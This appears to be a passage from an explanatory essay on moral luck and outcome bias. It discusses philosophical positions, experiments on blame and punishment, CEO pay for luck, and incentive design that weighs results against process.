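Some philosophers treat the extra blame as a guess about how careless somebody was. We rarely know this exactly, and harm is some evidence of greater carelessness. This can justify more suspicion of a driver we know nothing else about, but not more blame for Paul, because we know he was exactly as careless as Marta. It also doesn't remove luck in character, since a coward's behaviour may be excellent evidence of cowardice even if the cowardice comes from genes and upbringing.

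Another answer is that Paul should feel worse and do more than Marta, though he is no more blameworthy. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels *agent-regret*, regret about his own part in the event, which may make him want to compensate the family. Susan Wolf considers it a virtue, similar to generosity, to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions in this way. Critics reply that people think Paul deserves more blame, as well as wanting him to feel worse.

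Michael Zimmerman separates what people are responsible for from how much blame they deserve. In his view, Paul is responsible for a death and Marta is not, but they are equally blameworthy. He applies the same reasoning to people's circumstances, so someone who would have helped the Nazis but happened to move to Argentina is as blameworthy as someone who stayed and helped them. Critics find this hard to accept, especially when the person grew up in a peaceful society and never had to learn to resist a tyrant.

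David Enoch compares moral judgment with judging a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can say whether the choice was rational without knowing whether the ball went in, so judgments free of this kind of luck are possible. Enoch adds that how well people act in the circumstances they face predicts their future behaviour better than a single result does. Williams, however, thought that success could sometimes justify a choice, as it might for an artist who abandons his family to paint.

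Others accept moral luck and reject the principle that people deserve blame only for what they control. Michael Moore argues that we feel more guilt and resentment after harm because the person really is more blameworthy. Michael Otsuka proposes a compromise in which people who could not have avoided blame deserve none, but those who take a blameworthy gamble may deserve more blame if it ends badly. The lorry driver would then deserve no blame, but we could blame Paul more than Marta. An obvious objection is that Marta took the same gamble as Paul.

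### When people see both cases

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people blame an unlucky person more than a lucky one when they compare the two. In one story, Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a full bath while she answers the phone, and returns five minutes later to find him drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him.

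People who read only one of the stories judged Anna more harshly. The effect was moderate for blame (d = 0.39) and large for punishment (d = 0.79). When 95 other people read both stories, the average effect on blame was smaller but did not disappear (d = 0.24). Most of them blamed the two women equally, but many still wanted different punishments. A second pair of stories, about toymakers who use untested paint that may contain lead, gave similar results with 320 people:

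| Story | Blamed both people equally | Punished both people equally |
|---|---|---|
| The bath | 87% | 64% |
| The toymaker | 83% | 55% |

Some participants may have given matching answers just to appear consistent, but many gave different answers about punishment, which they rated by the same method as blame. Kneer and Machery conclude that most people don't believe in moral luck for blame, so there is little for philosophers to explain. The experiments show what most people think on reflection, though they can't show that most people are right.

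Separate experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń examined why people blame more harshly when they see only one case. In their story about the strawberry farmer whose workers' lodgings flooded, differences in perceived risk and negligence accounted for nearly all of the outcome's effect on blame, but only about a third of its effect on punishment. In a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection, they accounted for about a quarter of the effect on punishment. Hindsight bias therefore seems to explain most of the extra blame but much less of the extra punishment.

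These shares come from statistical models, which can't rule out that people first blamed the farmer and then raised their estimates of the risk to match. A better test is to change what people believe about the risk. Kneer and Skoczeń tried three methods of reducing the effect of the result, with these effect sizes in the flood story:

| Method | Blame, without and with the method | Punishment, without and with the method |
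|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk before reading the ending | 0.70 and 0.56 | 1.18 and 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learn which happened | 0.94 and 0.48 | 1.22 and 0.44 |
| Hear an expert put the risk at 5% | 0.70 and 0.38 | 1.18 and 0.63 |

Across both stories, estimating the risk beforehand did not significantly reduce the effect on blame, while the other two methods did. This is another reason for reviewers to record a grade as well as a probability beforehand.

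After hearing the expert, people who read about the flood no longer rated the farmer's negligence significantly higher than people who read that the river stayed low. They still blamed her somewhat more and wanted a clearly harsher punishment. So hindsight bias explains a lot of the blame, but some people also seem to think that harm itself calls for a penalty, though carelessness still matters to them. In the two studies about a driver in *They Should Have Known Better*, most participants chose a severe punishment only if the driver had been negligent and the result was also bad.

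### Reasons to let results count

There can be good reasons to attach consequences to results even if Marta and Paul are equally blameworthy. One is that effort is often hidden. Suppose a contractor looks after a company's backups, and the company can't see how carefully. Careful work costs the contractor an extra $300 a month and gives the monthly test a 95% chance of success, compared with 70% for careless work. To make care worthwhile, the bonus for a successful test must be at least:

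$300 / (0.95 − 0.70) = $1,200

A careful contractor still loses the bonus through bad luck in about one month out of 20, and a careless one collects it in 14. The scheme is often unfair in a single month, but it gives the contractor a reason to be careful. If the company could see the work, it could simply pay the contractor $300 to be careful.

Results also take less work to check than conduct does. Suppose one careless driver in 1,000 causes a serious accident each year. A $100,000 penalty for causing one then costs careless drivers the same on average as fining each of them $100 a year, and the police need to investigate only the accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions privacy as a related reason for punishing attempts less than completed crimes. Henning Jensen argues that everybody takes small risks, so blaming people for all of them would demand an impossible standard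 of care. But few drivers could pay a $100,000 penalty, and insurance that covers it gives them less reason to be careful.

Compensation is different because its purpose is to help the victim. The family of the dead pedestrian needs the same help whether Paul was slightly or extremely careless. Rulings based on results also set clear precedents, since it is easier to agree on whether a person died than on how careless a driver was. This lets people predict what a court will do, though a predictable rule can still be unfair.

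None of this requires punishing the unlucky more harshly in every case. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for American states, prescribes the same punishment for attempting at least some crimes as for completing them.

### The informativeness principle

In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström worked out which measurements an employer should use when it can't observe effort directly. His *informativeness principle* is that pay should depend on a measurement only if it adds information about effort to what the employer already has. Let *a* be the person's effort, *x* the result and *y* another measurement. The employer can ignore *y* if

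P(*y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*y* | *x*) for every level of effort *a*

This means that once the employer knows the result, the other measurement is equally likely whether the person worked hard or not.

The principle still allows an employer to account for luck it can measure. An oil company's chief executive can't control the price of oil, but the price helps the company interpret its profit. Suppose the company earns $100 million, of which $40 million comes from a jump in the oil price. An executive who receives 1% of profit gets $1 million, including $400,000 from the price rise. If the company subtracts the effect of the price before calculating pay, the executive gets $600,000. Had the price fallen and cost the company $40 million, the same correction would have raised pay from $200,000 to $600,000. The same kind of subtraction is used to remove luck from poker scores.

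Luck that nobody can measure stays in the result and makes pay riskier. In a simple textbook model, pay consists of a fixed amount plus a share *b* of the result, and the best share is

*b* = 1 / (1 + *rcσ*²)

where *r* is how much the person dislikes risk, *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes costly, and *σ*² is the variance that luck adds to the result. If *rcσ*² is 1, the best share is one half. If the employer can measure and remove three-quarters of the variance, the best share rises to 0.8. Removing luck therefore makes it sensible to tie pay more closely to results.

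The principle also supports using process records, which often contain information about effort that the result lacks. If the records show everything about the person's effort, the result adds no information about it, and pay should not depend on the result.

### Chief executives paid for luck

In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether companies exclude luck when they set chief executives' pay. They measured luck in several ways, using events that affected a company's performance but were outside the chief executive's control. Pay rose as much for a dollar of performance that came from luck as for a dollar of performance in general, so companies did not seem to exclude luck at all.

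One explanation is that some chief executives have gained control over how their pay is set. The finding that better-governed companies paid less for luck supports this. But companies may have other reasons to pay for luck. When the oil price rises, for example, rival companies may offer good executives more, and their current employers may have to match the offers. An executive can also sometimes protect a company against a fall in the price, so its losses may not be entirely bad luck.

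Later researchers reported that chief executives gained more from good luck than they lost from bad luck. That would be a more serious problem, because executives would profit from chance on average. If a lucky year adds $100,000 to an executive's pay and an equally likely unlucky year removes only $50,000, the executive gains an average of $25,000 a year from chance alone, and gains more by making the company's results more volatile. However, Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tested for this asymmetry in over 200 ways and concluded that it does not exist. Their finding removes a common argument that executives are taking more than they earn, but it doesn't show that companies are right to pay for luck at all.

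### Punishing accidents in a dice game

Chief executives may influence their own pay, but people also let luck affect the rewards and penalties they give when the recipient has no such influence. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice. The selfish die gave that player all the money on four of its six faces, an even split on one, and nothing on the last. The fair die favoured an even split, and the third die favoured giving everything away. Any die could produce any of the three results, so a player who chose the fair die could still take all the money by accident.

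The second player could then add or subtract up to $9 from the first player's money, at no personal cost. Thirty of these responders decided in advance what they would do for each combination of die and result. A selfish result lowered their response by $4.29 compared with an even split, while the first player's choice of the selfish die instead of the fair one lowered it by only $1.47. Of the 25 responders who varied their responses, 11 considered only the result, 14 considered both the result and the choice of die, and none considered only the choice of die.

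Some responders may just have wanted to even out the money. To measure this, Cushman and colleagues had other pairs use a single die that gave each result equally often, so the first player had no choice. Responders still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result than after an even split. The remaining $2.12 or so of the original $4.29 difference apparently depended on the first player having some control.

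Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents can teach people to be more careful, but only if those people can influence what happens next time. The payoffs in the game show how this could work. If the fair die gives an even split on four faces and each of the other results on one, choosing the selfish die earns the player $2.50 more on average and makes a selfish result 50 percentage points more likely. A $4.29 penalty for that result therefore costs the player about $2.15 more on average with the selfish die than with the fair one. This offsets most of the $2.50 gain, even if the responder never sees which die the player chose.

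In this game, though, responders knew which die the other player had chosen. They could have taught the same lesson by subtracting money from players who chose the selfish die, without punishing anyone who chose the fair die and was unlucky. The players were anonymous and met only once, so responders had no chance to benefit from the lesson. Cushman and colleagues think the habit may come from ordinary life, where people meet again and can lie about their intentions. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

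*To Punish or to Leave* describes a later version of the game in which some responders decided whether to keep their partner for another round. The researchers predicted that punishment would depend on both choice and result, but that the decision to keep a partner would depend on choice alone, because intentions predict future behaviour better than accidents do. But people don't always ignore results when deciding whom to trust. The students in Baron and Hershey's card experiment became more willing to trust a partner who had merely been lucky.

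### What penalties for bad results cost

A *defensive decision* protects the person who makes it at the expense of the person it is supposed to help. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of dying with the standard treatment and 8% with an unusual one. If the patient dies, the family sues in 10% of cases after the standard treatment but in 50% after the unusual one. The physician's risk of a lawsuit is therefore 1% with the standard treatment and 4% with the unusual one, which gives the physician a reason to choose the standard treatment even though it is more dangerous for the patient. Similarly, a surgeon whose pay depends on death rates can lower them by refusing the sickest patients.

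Penalties can also discourage risks worth taking. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of earning a company $1 million and a 30% chance of losing it $500,000, for an average gain of $550,000. The manager would get a $20,000 bonus for success but lose a promotion worth $60,000 after a failure:

0.7 × $20,000 − 0.3 × $60,000 = −$4,000

The manager has reason to turn the project down, even though the company would want it. A large company can run 100 such projects and expect most of the luck to cancel out, but the manager's career may depend on one. Overseers who refuse too many of an AI agent's actions may be responding to a similar incentive. How strongly people respond is uncertain, since the earlier experiment on delegated investments found no extra caution among people who knew an evaluator would see their results.

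Third, penalties can lead people to hide their mistakes. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose but no harm follows. Reporting the mistake brings a penalty equivalent to $500. Hiding it brings a penalty of $2,000 if somebody finds out, which happens 10% of the time, so the average penalty for hiding it is $200. To make reporting worthwhile, the hospital must reduce the penalty for a reported mistake below $200 or raise the penalty for a hidden one above $5,000. A smaller penalty for reporting is usually better, because a nurse facing a $5,000 penalty has a stronger reason to destroy the evidence. Agents in Brownback and Kuhn's game hid their unlucky rolls more often than their lucky ones. If staff do the same, the hospital loses records it needs to learn whether its decisions are good.

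### Choosing between results and process

The best basis for rewards and penalties depends on how much luck affects the result and how much of the decision the organisation can see:

| Basis | Where it works best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Many similar decisions, little luck, effort that is hard to see | Deliveries that must arrive undamaged |
| Process | Few decisions, rare or severe harm, a good record of what the person knew and did | Approval of an irreversible database change |
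| Both | Enough results to be informative, but an incomplete record of effort | Surgery with common complications, or running a company |

Results are a poor basis for judging someone who makes only a few risky decisions, such as a surgeon who does few operations. But judging people by their process can also fail, because they may complete every item on a checklist without thinking. An organisation that rewards good process should therefore check, over many cases, whether people who score well on process get better results.

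Where both the decision and the result count, a company can base a bonus on several years of results after subtracting the luck it can measure, and withhold it from anyone who took a forbidden risk, even a successful one. Using several years gives good and bad luck more time to cancel out. The company should choose its measures of luck in advance, or executives will ask for a correction only after bad years.

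Compensation should come from a separate fund or from insurance, so that a victim's needs don't determine the grade for the driver's decision. Marta and Paul would then receive the same penalty for driving with unchecked brakes, and an insurer would pay the dead woman's family. Penalizing drivers like Marta even when nobody gets hurt would require inspections before accidents happen.
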